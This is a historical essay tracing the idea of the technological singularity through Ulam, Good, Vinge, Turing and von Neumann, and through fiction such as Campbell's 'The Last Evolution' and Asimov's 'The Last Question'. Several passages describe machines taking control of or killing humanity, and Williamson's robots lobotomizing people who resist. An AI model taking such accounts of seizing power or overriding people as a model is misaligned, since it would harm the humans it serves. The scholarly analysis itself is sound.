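# The technological singularity: its origin in academic writing and in science fiction

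## What "technological singularity" means and what would count as its origin

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster and further than people can control or foresee. The intelligence might belong to a machine or to people who have extended their minds with computers, networks or biology, an approach called intelligence amplification. Histories of the idea repeatedly mention three people. The first is the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, whose friend Stanislaw Ulam published his remark about a coming "singularity" in 1958. The British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s.

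Writers disagree about which of them to credit. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces the modern term to von Neumann. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, credited Vinge with coining the word. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes Ulam, Good and Vinge, and says that many people credit Vinge. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, start much earlier, with the French philosopher Condorcet in 1795. They credit von Neumann with first applying "singularity" to technology and Vinge with the full phrase "technological singularity", which they date to 1988. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, dates Vinge's coinage to a 1993 essay.

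Some of this disagreement comes from wrong dates. *Technological singularity*, an EBSCO reference article, says that von Neumann used the term "in 1958", which is a year after he died and the year of Ulam's tribute to him. But correct dates would not end the dispute, because these writers are looking for the origins of different things. Some are looking for the first person to use the word, and others for the first person to make the claim, though the word covers at least three claims.

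### Three claims under one word

Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

Accelerating Change is the school of thought of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

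The Event Horizon is Vinge's school. It holds that human brains have produced all technology so far, and that once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that greater-than-human intelligence creates a prediction horizon, beyond which people cannot foresee anything. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess as well as it did.

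Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a mind made smarter by technology can use its greater intelligence to make itself smarter again. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, so intelligence rises far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits.

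The three core claims support one another, but none of them requires the other two. If human engineers kept improving computers along a steady exponential curve, no machine designed its own successor, and forecasters read the curve correctly, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. The physicist Eric Chaisson holds a similar view. By Eden's account, he accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will arrive, but denies that its arrival would be a more important break in history than earlier steps in the growth of complexity.

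A horizon is also possible without acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. No machine improves another, but Y still eventually passes X. If people cannot predict what a greater intelligence will do, their foresight ends at that point. The crossing may look sudden, because the range of human intelligence is narrow and people notice differences within it much more than differences below it.

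An intelligence explosion could follow decades of technological stagnation if one laboratory happened to build a machine able to redesign itself. Its outcome might also be predictable. A weak chess player cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can foresee that Deep Blue will win, and Yudkowsky's strong claim is a roughly similar forecast of where the process ends.

The strong claims conflict with each other. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what the world will be like in 2099. If the Event Horizon claim is right, no such forecast is possible, and if the Intelligence Explosion claim is right, the forecast is wrong because progress would no longer run at the pace of human engineers.

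Sandberg traced Yudkowsky's three-part division of 2007 back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. He found nine meanings of the term in the literature, including a crisis brought on by growing complexity and the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, and he grouped the main ones under the same three headings as Yudkowsky. Eden instead argues that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and that this combination makes the term coherent. His definition describes many recent accounts fairly, but it fits poorly with his own history of the term. Ulam's sentence reporting von Neumann's use of the word describes accelerating technology and a break in human affairs, but it doesn't mention a superhuman mind, so it contains only two of Eden's three elements.

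### The borrowed mathematics

The term "singularity" came to technology from mathematics and physics, where it has more than one exact meaning. These meanings differ in the same ways as the claims made about a technological singularity.

The simplest kind is a pole, a point at which a function goes to infinity. The function 1/(1 − t) has a pole at t = 1. Its value is 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and it passes every finite number before t reaches 1. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point* defines an essential singularity as an isolated point at which a function of a complex variable (a number with a real and an imaginary part) has no limit, finite or infinite. The function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. As z approaches 0 along the positive numbers, the function goes to infinity, and along the negative numbers it goes to zero. Along the imaginary axis it circles the origin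 endlessly at distance 1. Weisstein's *Weierstrass-Casorati Theorem* states that in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, the function comes arbitrarily close to every value. By Picard's stronger theorem, it takes every finite value infinitely often, with at most one exception, which for e^(1/z) is zero.

A pole therefore illustrates runaway growth, because the curve keeps rising as it nears the pole. An essential singularity better illustrates lost foresight, because the function has no single value to extrapolate towards near it. Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", though a mathematician may also use "essential" in its everyday sense.

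In physics, "singularity" means a breakdown of spacetime, and the best-known case lies at the centre of a black hole. It is easily confused with the event horizon, the surface around the black hole from inside which nothing, not even light, can escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes how differently the two behave. A distant observer who watches someone fall in sees her slow down and seem to freeze just above the horizon, and never sees her cross. She herself notices nothing unusual as she crosses the horizon, which no local measurement could locate, and her path ends at the singularity.

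When people say that nobody can see past the singularity, they are describing an event horizon, so Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's school, "Event Horizon", is the accurate one. Taken literally, the comparison implies that people living through the change might feel nothing special at the moment of no return, though those who use it seldom draw that conclusion. Eden thinks the term appears to come from black holes and not from mathematics. Many later writers explain it that way, but the tribute in which Eden finds the origin uses the phrase "essential singularity", which is a term from complex analysis.

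### When growth reaches infinity

Exponential growth, however fast, never reaches infinity as a function does at a pole. Suppose that some measure of machine capability starts at 1 and doubles every two years. It reaches 1,024 after 20 years and about a million after 40. It will eventually pass any given number, but it is finite on every date.

Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the last, because each better machine speeds up the work on the next. The doublings take 2 years, then 1 year, then 6 months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

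| Doublings | Capability | Time needed if each doubling takes two years | Time needed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 4 years less about 34 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 years | 4 years less about 2 minutes |

At the end of each doubling in the last column, capability equals 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years. The smooth curve through those points is a hyperbola with a pole at t = 4, so mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic. Sandberg discusses a model that covers both cases, in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and the exponent φ sets how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if φ is less than 1, growth is slower than that. If φ is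 even slightly greater than 1, the model has a singularity, because X reaches infinity on a finite date. In the four-year example, φ is 2.

Writers on the singularity have not consistently distinguished exponential growth from faster kinds. Walsh complains that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds that most authors who model an intelligence explosion have meant faster growth, usually hyperbolic. His example is a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. The first doubling takes 7.5 months, and by month 17.9 intelligence is a thousand times its starting level. Thorstad insists on the difference because exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

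Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. On his reading, a pole in a growth model, where the modelled quantity becomes infinite, marks a date by which the model must have stopped applying because something it left out has taken over. This is still a strong prediction, but of a change of regime rather than of infinite growth.

A feedback loop does not guarantee even exponential growth. Walsh imagines a machine that keeps improving itself, but each gain is half the size of the one before. Starting from 1, it gains 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and it never reaches 2. The halving produces a ceiling here because it applies to the gains, not to the waiting times as in the four-year example. Walsh also points out that any claim about such growth depends on the scale used for intelligence, since exponential growth is a straight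 line on a logarithmic scale. An author who describes machines that improve machines has therefore described an explosion only if they also claim that the improvements are large enough and come quickly enough.

### Four questions to ask of each text

Because the word and the claims can come apart, a search for the origin has to look for them separately. Four questions do this:

1. Does the author use the word "singularity" for a break in human history that technology brings about?
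2. Does the author state the feedback loop, in which each improved machine makes the next improvement larger or faster?
3. Does the author claim a prediction horizon?
4. Does the author argue as a scholar or tell a story?

The word "singularity" is the easiest to check. Ulam used it, and Good did not in his often-quoted passage. For the feedback loop, the improved machine has to do some of the improving. Machines becoming cleverer than people is not enough, since that also happens in Sandberg's linear takeover, which has no loop. For the prediction horizon, the author has to say not just that life will change a great deal but that people now cannot know what comes after, and give greater-than-human intelligence as the reason.

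This report does not treat the origin of the idea of accelerating change as a separate question, because that would be too broad. Eden's list of people who have tried to describe accelerating change with a single law goes back to the historian Henry Adams in 1904, and an origin that early would explain little about machines that think.

People take sides on the last question because, in a common account, the singularity came from scholars and science fiction merely borrowed it. But "academic" is a matter of degree. Journal articles, such as Thorstad's in *Philosophical Studies*, are at one end because other specialists check them before publication. Next come invited chapters in scholarly volumes, such as Good's 1965 text in the series *Advances in Computers*. An editor chooses the author, who may then speculate more freely than a referee would like. Symposium papers are presented to researchers,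 often with little checking beforehand, and magazine columns have to satisfy only an editor with general readers in mind. Vinge published in both of the last two forms.

Place of publication is an unreliable guide to whether a text is academic. Ulam's sentence appeared in a respected journal, the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, but it reports a conversation in a memorial tribute and offers no argument. Vinge's 1993 paper was written for a symposium and makes an argument, but Walsh cites it from a magazine, the *Whole Earth Review*, and Thorstad counts it among the popular works that brought the idea to the public. A sensible working rule is to call a text academic if its author argues for a claim to an audience of scholars, whether or not it was peer reviewed.

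The rule applies to texts rather than people, which matters for Vinge. The EBSCO article describes him as a science fiction writer, while Walsh calls him a computer scientist and science fiction author. If sorted by occupation, he could be used as evidence for an origin in either academic writing or science fiction, but a novel and a symposium paper he wrote are easy to tell apart.

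## Stories of self-improving machines before 1960

Satirists, playwrights and magazine writers had been imagining the rise of machines for almost a century before Good published his argument. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machine intelligence, dates a first version of the argument to 1959. Every story in this section was written before then.

Many of the stories describe succession, in which machines replace people as the dominant beings on Earth. Self-improvement is a different event, in which machines design better machines, and only it involves the feedback loop. Succession could happen without self-improvement if human engineers built all the machines that replaced people. Machines could also improve one another for ages while people lived comfortably beside them.

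### Machines that replace people

The English writer Samuel Butler lived in New Zealand for four years. The book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he obtained Charles Darwin's newly published *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In June 1863 he applied evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He described the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life". In the passage that lukeprog quotes, he warned that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves and act on their own. This power would do for machines what intellect had done for people, and "in the course of ages" people would become the inferior race. Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately.

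People do all the improving in this account. Butler came a little closer to describing a loop in *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about an imaginary country. Machines have allowed the population to grow so large that it can no longer live without them, so machines shape people as much as people make machines. The two depend on each other, but people still design the machines. Butler also thought he could see fairly well where this would end. Unless people accept "much present suffering" and give up their machines, they will become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people. Some characters in the novel expect to be better off that way.

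The letter is a satire written as an argument, with observations about how machines have changed, a forecast and a recommendation. Butler said in a later preface that it was the first part of *Erewhon* he wrote.

Laurence Manning later made the same point more bluntly in an American magazine story, *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), in which explorers find extraterrestrial robots living in caverns on Earth. The robots laugh at humans for believing they are the masters of their technology, because the robots see "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!" The line comes from *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a book chapter on early twentieth-century ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve.

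In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in Prague early in 1921 and introduced the word "robot" to English, robots are artificial workers of biochemical material who carry out most of the production in the factory that makes them. They cannot make better robots, though, and they cannot make any without the secret formula that the factory's founder locked in a safe. A human scientist makes the only improvement in the plot by giving some robots pain and irritability, which leads to a revolt that kills all of humanity except one man. By then the formula no longer exists, so the robots face extinction too, until two of them seem to develop the capacity for love and human-like reproduction.

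lukeprog describes the play as a story of robots that "grow in power and intelligence", which is true, but they owe the growth to the scientist and the factory. Čapek himself thought that critics paid the robots too much attention. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a web page on the play, quotes his reply that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

Two postwar stories are also about power passing to machines. In the American writer Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), as lukeprog summarizes it, a race of machines has orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They obey so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomize people who resist. The timeline includes the story for its warning about badly specified goals, which would hold even if the machines never improved.

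In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), an engineer connects the computers of 96 billion planets into one calculator. When asked whether there is a God, it replies that now there is. The jump in power is enormous and sudden, but it happens because the engineer closes a switch, not because one machine designs another.

### Campbell's *The Last Evolution*

John W. Campbell, an American who later edited the magazine *Astounding* and published Vinge in the 1960s, wrote a much closer forerunner of the intelligence explosion. *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) begins in the year 2538, when the human population has fallen from a peak of almost ten billion to two million and people live at leisure while intelligent machines do the work. A few people still do science alongside the machines, leaping to conclusions without knowing how, while the machines reach correct conclusions by slow, sure logic.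 Then invaders from another star attack with a ray that kills all living tissue but leaves machines unharmed. The machines and two human scientists, Roal and Trest, have a few days before the main fleet arrives.

In the first, small change, a machine called X-5638 fits itself with a copy of the invaders' force screen. Roal remarks that it has already changed itself, while people would need thousands of years. Nearly all the machines in the laboratories then pool their knowledge and, in a day, build a new kind of thinking machine, F-1. When F-1 asks Roal what he is thinking about, he wonders aloud why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls all the way into the proton. In less than a night, F-1 works out from that hint how to release energy by annihilating matter, which people had failed to do for six centuries, and builds F-2, which runs on this energy. F-2 is half the size of a man and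 has unlimited memory. F-1 burns out its generators in the process, and F-2 dissolves it instead of repairing it, explaining that "my type is better".

F-2 and the machines it directs cannot save humanity. By the end of the next day's battle, Roal and Trest are the last people alive, sheltered under a protective dome. Roal consoles himself with the thought that evolution has one more stage to come, a machine of "pure, living force". F-2 acts on this idea. It builds a power plant almost five hundred feet high and uses it to make a small globe of energy, but the globe attacks F-2, which destroys it and tries again. By dawn the second attempt has produced a golden sphere that doubles in size, overtakes the invading fleet and sends it home.

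In this story, machines repeatedly design better machines. The older machines build F-1, F-1 builds F-2, and F-2 builds the being of force. These three steps take about two days, after six centuries of development. They form a feedback loop because each step helps with the next. F-1's pooled knowledge yields the new source of energy, and F-2, which runs on that energy, can build the far larger plant that the last step requires.

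The story still falls short of an intelligence explosion. The steps are fast, but they do not get faster as they would in hyperbolic growth, where doubling times shrink. F-1 took a day, F-2 part of a night, and the being of force most of a day and a night. People also supply the key ideas. Both F-2 and the being of force start from a remark by Roal, and F-2 tells the two men that their "swift brains have leapt ahead of us". Good's machine needs no such help, because it is already better than people at designing machines.

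The process also stops. F-2, the narrator, is writing about 125,000 years later, when beings of force exist in "countless millions", but describes no better design after that second dawn. Campbell's title calls this the last evolution, and F-2 calls the new beings eternal and omniscient, which leaves nothing to improve. A reader might instead suspect that progress stopped because the people whose hunches drove it were dead, but the story does not raise that possibility.

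The golden sphere tells the invaders that its intelligence is beyond their comprehension. This describes a gap between its mind and theirs, and does not imply a prediction horizon for people in 1932. The frame of the story suggests that those people could know the future, since F-2 is sending its record back through time so that they can read what will happen to them.

### Other machines that design machines

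The British author S. Fowler Wright wrote about machines that design machines before Campbell did. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* tentatively calls him the first writer for American pulp magazines to do so. His story *Automata*, published in *Weird Tales* in 1929, extends the accelerating technology of his day into the far future. Its machines first do without human maintenance, then reproduce, then design their own offspring, and finally replace people. *Automata* is a less certain case than *The Last Evolution*, because designing offspring is self-improvement only if the offspring are better, and it is a loop only if they are also better designers.

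Wright's story is a stronger case for the prediction horizon. Its narrator looks back on people of the early twentieth century admiring machines that could make a newspaper or a needle, and says they could no more have imagined what was coming than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter "could foresee the dim magnificence of a cathedral dome". Vinge's school gives nearly the same reason for the horizon, that a lesser mind cannot foresee the works of a greater one. But Wright makes the comparison in passing, and then describes what followed.

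Campbell returned to the subject in 1935 with *The Machine*, published in *Astounding* under the name Don A. Stuart. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a human-like race on another planet builds a thinking machine and gives it the task of making better versions of itself. The story presents self-improvement much more clearly than the 1932 one, because no war speeds up the process and the machine doesn't wait for a human hint once it has its task. But Campbell was interested in the people. The improved machine meets their every need, and they lose their intelligence and their ability to look after themselves, and come to worship it. It decides that it is harming them and leaves. A collection of Campbell's work reprinted the story in 1952, as the blogger mporcius (2021) notes.

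By the 1950s the theme was familiar enough for writers to vary it. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), killer robots built for a war between East and West gain the ability to design their own successors after their makers can no longer safely go near them. In *Crabs on the Island* (1958), by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, machines improve by natural selection, so none of them needs to understand how to design a better one. An inventor releases small self-copying robots on an island to compete for metal, expecting the contest to breed better weapons. The contest does produce better weapons, and one of the robots kills him.

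Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) has the clearest description of machines improving themselves without people. It follows a line of computers from the year 2061 to the end of the universe. The first, Multivac, already adjusts and corrects itself, because no human could do so quickly enough. Many ages later, people have long had no part in making the computer, now called the Universal AC. Each Universal AC designs and builds a "more capable successor" and merges its own data and individuality into it.

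Asimov's loop is also very slow, because each machine spends "a million years or more" gathering the data it needs to design the next. If each successor were twice as capable as the last, capability would grow exponentially, but it would double at most once every million years, and a thousandfold gain would take at least ten million. Data gathering limits the pace, so even a much better designer would not speed it up.

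Humans in Asimov's story merge with the computer instead of being replaced by it. Their minds leave their bodies, join with one another and finally join with the computer, each losing its identity in a way that Asimov describes as "somehow not a loss but a gain". Long before this, people can no longer picture what the computer is made of, but they keep asking it whether the running-down of the universe can be reversed, and they still understand its reply.

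The word "singularity" plays no part in these plots, and every history of the term discussed so far dates its use for technology to von Neumann or later.

| Text | What happens to people | Do machines improve machines? | Prediction horizon? | Argument or story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | They become the inferior race | No, people improve them | No | Satirical argument, then a novel |
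| Čapek, 1921 | Robots kill all but one | No | No | Play |
| Wright, 1929 | Machines replace them | Machines design their own offspring | Nearly | Story |
| Campbell, 1932 | Invaders kill them and machines inherit | Yes, three steps in about two days, with human hints | No | Story |
| Campbell, 1935 | They decline until the machine leaves | Yes, as its assigned task | No | Story |
| Williamson, 1947 | Machines control their lives | Open | No | Story |
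| Brown, 1954 | They create a machine that claims to be God | No, an engineer links existing machines | No | Story |
| Asimov, 1956 | They merge with the machine | Yes, a million years or more per step | No | Story |

### How far this weakens the academic claim

Campbell's fiction refutes the claim that scholars thought of self-improving machines first and storytellers borrowed the idea. *The Last Evolution* described a chain of machines designing better machines 27 years before Good's first version of the idea, and three years after that story Campbell made self-improvement a machine's explicit task. The timeline by lukeprog obscures this because it credits the intelligence explosion to Good. It mentions *The Last Evolution* only as a further reference under Butler's warning of 1863, which places it among stories of machines succeeding humans. Listing it under the intelligence explosion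 would support lukeprog's own conclusion that such ideas grew gradually over decades rather than coming from a few great minds.

Campbell described the loop before Good did, and Good recommended taking science fiction seriously, but neither fact shows that Good took the idea from Campbell. It is simple enough for two people to have had it independently.

Science could also have influenced the fiction. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener, later the founder of cybernetics, taught Campbell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Butler took his starting point from Darwin, and the planet in *The Machine* is called Dwranl, a near-anagram of "Darwin". The fiction also reached politicians such as Winston Churchill, who discussed *R.U.R.* in a 1931 essay on the next fifty years.

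Scientists of the time speculated more cautiously. In 1929, the year of *Automata*, the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, a long essay on the far future. He proposed hollow globes in space that would house tens of thousands of people and build more globes, and he expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts. But he thought that, unlike in Wright's story, people would use artificial life as a servant and would not let it "evolve freely except for experimental purposes".

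None of the stories argues that real machines would repeatedly improve themselves. Butler makes an argument, but about machines that do not improve themselves, and Campbell gives no reason to believe that real machines would do what his do. Roal does give one premise, that machines can change overnight while living things need thousands of years. But fast change is not enough for an explosion if the gains shrink, and in *The Last Evolution* they do not shrink only because Campbell wrote three successful steps. Walsh's example of a machine whose gains halve each time is a serious problem for an argument that an explosion will happen, but not for a story in which one does.

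The mechanisms are equally hard to criticize. F-1's breakthrough depends on Roal's guess that a proton and an electron might bend space so sharply that they enter a new space. This guess doesn't explain how a machine would design a better machine.

Even a plain mistake does a story little harm. One of Asimov's characters calculates that humans, doubling in number every ten years, will fill a thousand galaxies in a century, which is about right, then a million in a thousand years and the whole known universe in ten thousand. At that rate, they would fill a million galaxies in two centuries and the hundred billion that his companion mentions in less than four. The last date is off by a factor of more than 25, but this doesn't affect the plot. In a scholar's forecast, a critic would attack such an error first.

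Campbell's story sets its invasion in 2538, and in Asimov's story the question is first asked in 2061. Neither writer based his date on a trend in the machines of his time, so readers could not call it a failed forecast if the year passed without the event.

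## Turing, von Neumann and Ulam, 1949 to 1958

Campbell wrote about machines that design better machines but gave no reason to think a real machine could do this. John von Neumann gave part of a reason in December 1949, in five lectures at the University of Illinois on what he called automata, a word he used for living organisms as well as machines. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would take control. Ulam put the word "singularity" into print in his 1958 obituary of von Neumann. Later writers often cite these three texts together, although their claims are all different.

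### A machine that builds its equal

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) tried to reconcile two observations that seem to contradict each other. Living things reproduce, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become far more complicated. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. This seems necessary, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the other, along with rules for putting it together. If that were always so, machines could build only machines simpler than themselves, and each generation would be simpler than the last. Von Neumann called this tendency "degenerative".

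To show that it has exceptions, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts come in about a dozen simple kinds, such as rigid bars, switches that work like nerve cells, and muscle-like pieces that contract. A chain of bars can carry a description of any machine X in binary code, with a side piece at a joint for 1 and none for 0. He wrote this description as φ(X).

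He then needed three machines. A is a builder that follows any description φ(X) and assembles X, using up the description as it goes. B is a copier that turns one description into two. C is a controller that switches the others on and off in this order:

1. B makes two copies of φ(X).
2. A builds X and uses up one copy.
3. C ties X to the remaining copy and cuts the pair loose.

The result is X with its own description attached. If X is the combined machine A + B + C, then given φ(A + B + C), the machine produces another A + B + C with the same description attached, and so has reproduced itself. Von Neumann pointed out that the argument is not circular, because he had defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose this one. The machine also does not need to contain a description of its description, and so on without end, because A follows the description as instructions and B only copies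 it.

He concluded from this that automata below some critical size can build only simpler automata. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with each automaton building others more complicated and capable than itself. He guessed that the minimum number of parts was in the millions. For comparison, he took the size of a digital computer to be 5,000 vacuum tubes.

Von Neumann's vocabulary resembles that of nuclear weapons, on which he had worked at Los Alamos. A chain reaction dies out in a piece of uranium below the critical size and grows in one above it. More than half a century later, Yudkowsky used the same comparison to explain an intelligence explosion, and lukeprog judges that von Neumann "came very close" to the idea in 1949.

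Von Neumann came close in what he asserted, but he proved much less. His construction shows that a machine can build another as complex as itself. To get a more complex one, he added a fourth machine, D, to the description. A + B + C carrying φ(A + B + C + D) builds A + B + C + D, which contains more than its parent. But the parent already carried the plan for D, and von Neumann accepted that a complete description of a machine is as complex as the machine. The next generation also contains D but adds nothing new.

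New complexity therefore has to come from changes to the description. Von Neumann considered random changes, which he compared to mutations. A change to the part that describes A, B or C usually makes the next generation sterile, while a change to the part that describes D gives the offspring a modified machine, D′, which it passes on. Nothing in the model makes D′ better than D. Even a better D′ would not obviously start a feedback loop, because D plays no part in building the next generation.

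In a manuscript that he began in 1952, von Neumann listed five questions about automata, the last of which was whether they could build increasingly complicated and more efficient successors. He promised positive answers to the others, but said that an answer to this one would have limited relevance until the question had a clearer meaning, especially the word "efficiency". *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, describes his aim as a search for a threshold beyond which machines reproduce while "possibly" becoming more complex.

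Von Neumann's argument was about "complication", not intelligence. By complication he meant the ability to do difficult things, and he suggested counting parts as a crude measure of it. His machines don't have to understand what they are building. In the same lectures he compared computers unfavorably with brains, estimating that they used about 200,000 times as much energy as a nerve cell for each elementary operation. He thought engineers might be close to the most complicated machines they could build without fundamentally new theory, but added that such a statement could sound "awfully ridiculous 5 years later". He didn't predict that machines would overtake people. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted to use self-reproduction and evolution to produce automata complex enough to solve real problems.

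The word "explosive" is not entirely reliable either. The philosopher Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, had no recording. He worked from a typescript with gaps and missing words, two sets of notes from the audience, and von Neumann's outline, and he warned that he had edited the text heavily. The claim about a threshold is more secure, because von Neumann had already made it in a 1948 lecture that he published himself in 1951. In the passage lukeprog quotes from that lecture, von Neumann says that automata above the minimum level can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities", but he does not mention an explosion. The Illinois text was not published until 1966, a year after Good's chapter on the intelligence explosion.

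### Turing expects machines to take control

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, made the prediction that von Neumann did not. He gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester on which a guest spoke and a panel then discussed the subject. The regular panellists included the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had both worked with Turing during the war, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing was arguing in front of scholars, but his audience was the general public, so the talk falls just outside academic writing under the rule that such writing addresses scholars.

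Turing thought it probable that once machines began to think, they "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. lukeprog fairly lists the talk as an early account of machines taking over soon after they become intelligent. But a rapid takeover doesn't need a feedback loop, as Sandberg's linear takeover model shows.

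Turing came closest to describing a self-improvement loop when he gave his reasons for expecting machines to overtake people. They would learn from experience, they would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Machines that learn from each other improve without human help, but they are not designing better machines, and Turing did not claim that each gain would make the next one larger or quicker. People also improve by teaching one another, and this is not considered an intelligence explosion. Turing did not claim a prediction horizon either, and he thought he could foresee that machines would be in charge.

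Turing did draw on fiction in the talk, saying that the machines would take control in the way described in Butler's *Erewhon*. Two years later the American engineer Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, opened his technical survey *Computers and Automata* (Shannon, 1953) with *Erewhon* and its gradually evolving machines, and then covered von Neumann's self-reproducing ones. Butler gave both men an image of machines rising to power, but his books contain no feedback loop that they could have taken from him.

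### One sentence on page 5

By 1958, von Neumann had described machines that build more capable machines, and Turing had forecast that machines would take over. Ulam mentioned neither idea in his 1958 tribute to von Neumann, which introduced the word "singularity".

Ulam had been von Neumann's friend for 25 years when the American Mathematical Society asked him for an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) described his friend's life, then shared personal recollections, and then surveyed the mathematics. The singularity appears on page 5, in the recollections. Slightly earlier on that page, Ulam describes von Neumann's love of gossip and how he judged other scientists. The paragraph that mentions the singularity begins with von Neumann's awareness that mathematicians value their work partly for its beauty. Von Neumann once worried that civilization might stop valuing abstract science,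 and Ulam quotes him: "The interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease".

Ulam writes that one conversation with von Neumann centred on ever faster technological progress and changes in the way people live, a trend that "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". He adds that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form after that point. Ulam reports the conversation without quotation marks. He ends the paragraph there and turns to von Neumann's sense of humour in the next.

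Ulam doesn't date the conversation, name the participants, or say who used the word "singularity". From the context, von Neumann was almost certainly one participant and Ulam was likely another. The main verb, "centered", is in the past tense, but "gives the appearance" is in the present, so the last part could be a report of what von Neumann said or Ulam's own comment. Since Ulam put quotation marks around the remark immediately before it, their absence here probably means that he wasn't claiming to quote von Neumann. Von Neumann may well have said "singularity", but we can't tell from this sentence.

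An earlier draft doesn't settle the matter, because the singularity sentence reads the same there as in the published version. Ulam sent this first version to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, explaining that he had written it "in haste" to meet a deadline. Oppenheimer answered on 9 January that he "would not change a word" (letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958), but Ulam did make other changes before publication.

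One of those changes helps to decide whether he meant "essential" in its mathematical sense. On the page after the singularity sentence, Ulam says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". This is also a term from complex analysis, and it means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. The draft has "analytic prolongation", so Ulam had revised the phrase to use the standard English term. A continuation cannot pass through a singularity, so someone who describes forecasting as analytic continuation would naturally use "singularity" for a point where forecasting fails.

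The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder also defends the technical reading in *What is a singularity?* (2014), a post on her blog Backreaction. Her example is e^(−1/x) near x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero through positive numbers, the function, its slope and all its higher derivatives approach zero. A forecaster at x = 0 who knew all these values would predict that the function stays at zero forever, and would be wrong as soon as x increased. On this reading, "essential singularity" means that even perfect knowledge of the present doesn't let anyone predict what follows. Hossenfelder goes too far in saying that no series of any kind can describe a function around such a point, because a Laurent series, which allows negative powers of x, can describe this one.

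But ever faster progress looks more like a curve rising to a pole than like this one, which goes flat. "Essential" could also mean "fundamental", as in ordinary English. The technical meaning is still likelier, given the metaphor on the next page. Ulam wrote that page, however, so any support it gives the technical meaning also makes it more likely that the wording was his and not von Neumann's.

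The sentence does not connect the singularity with intelligent machines, though Ulam had plenty of room to make the connection. He discusses von Neumann's computers for several pages, then gives one paragraph to automata and refers readers to a companion article in the same memorial issue. That article, Shannon's *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958), lists self-reproduction among the problems of the field. Ulam knew the subject well. According to Burks, he suggested that von Neumann study self-reproduction on a grid of cells, which became the later version of the theory.

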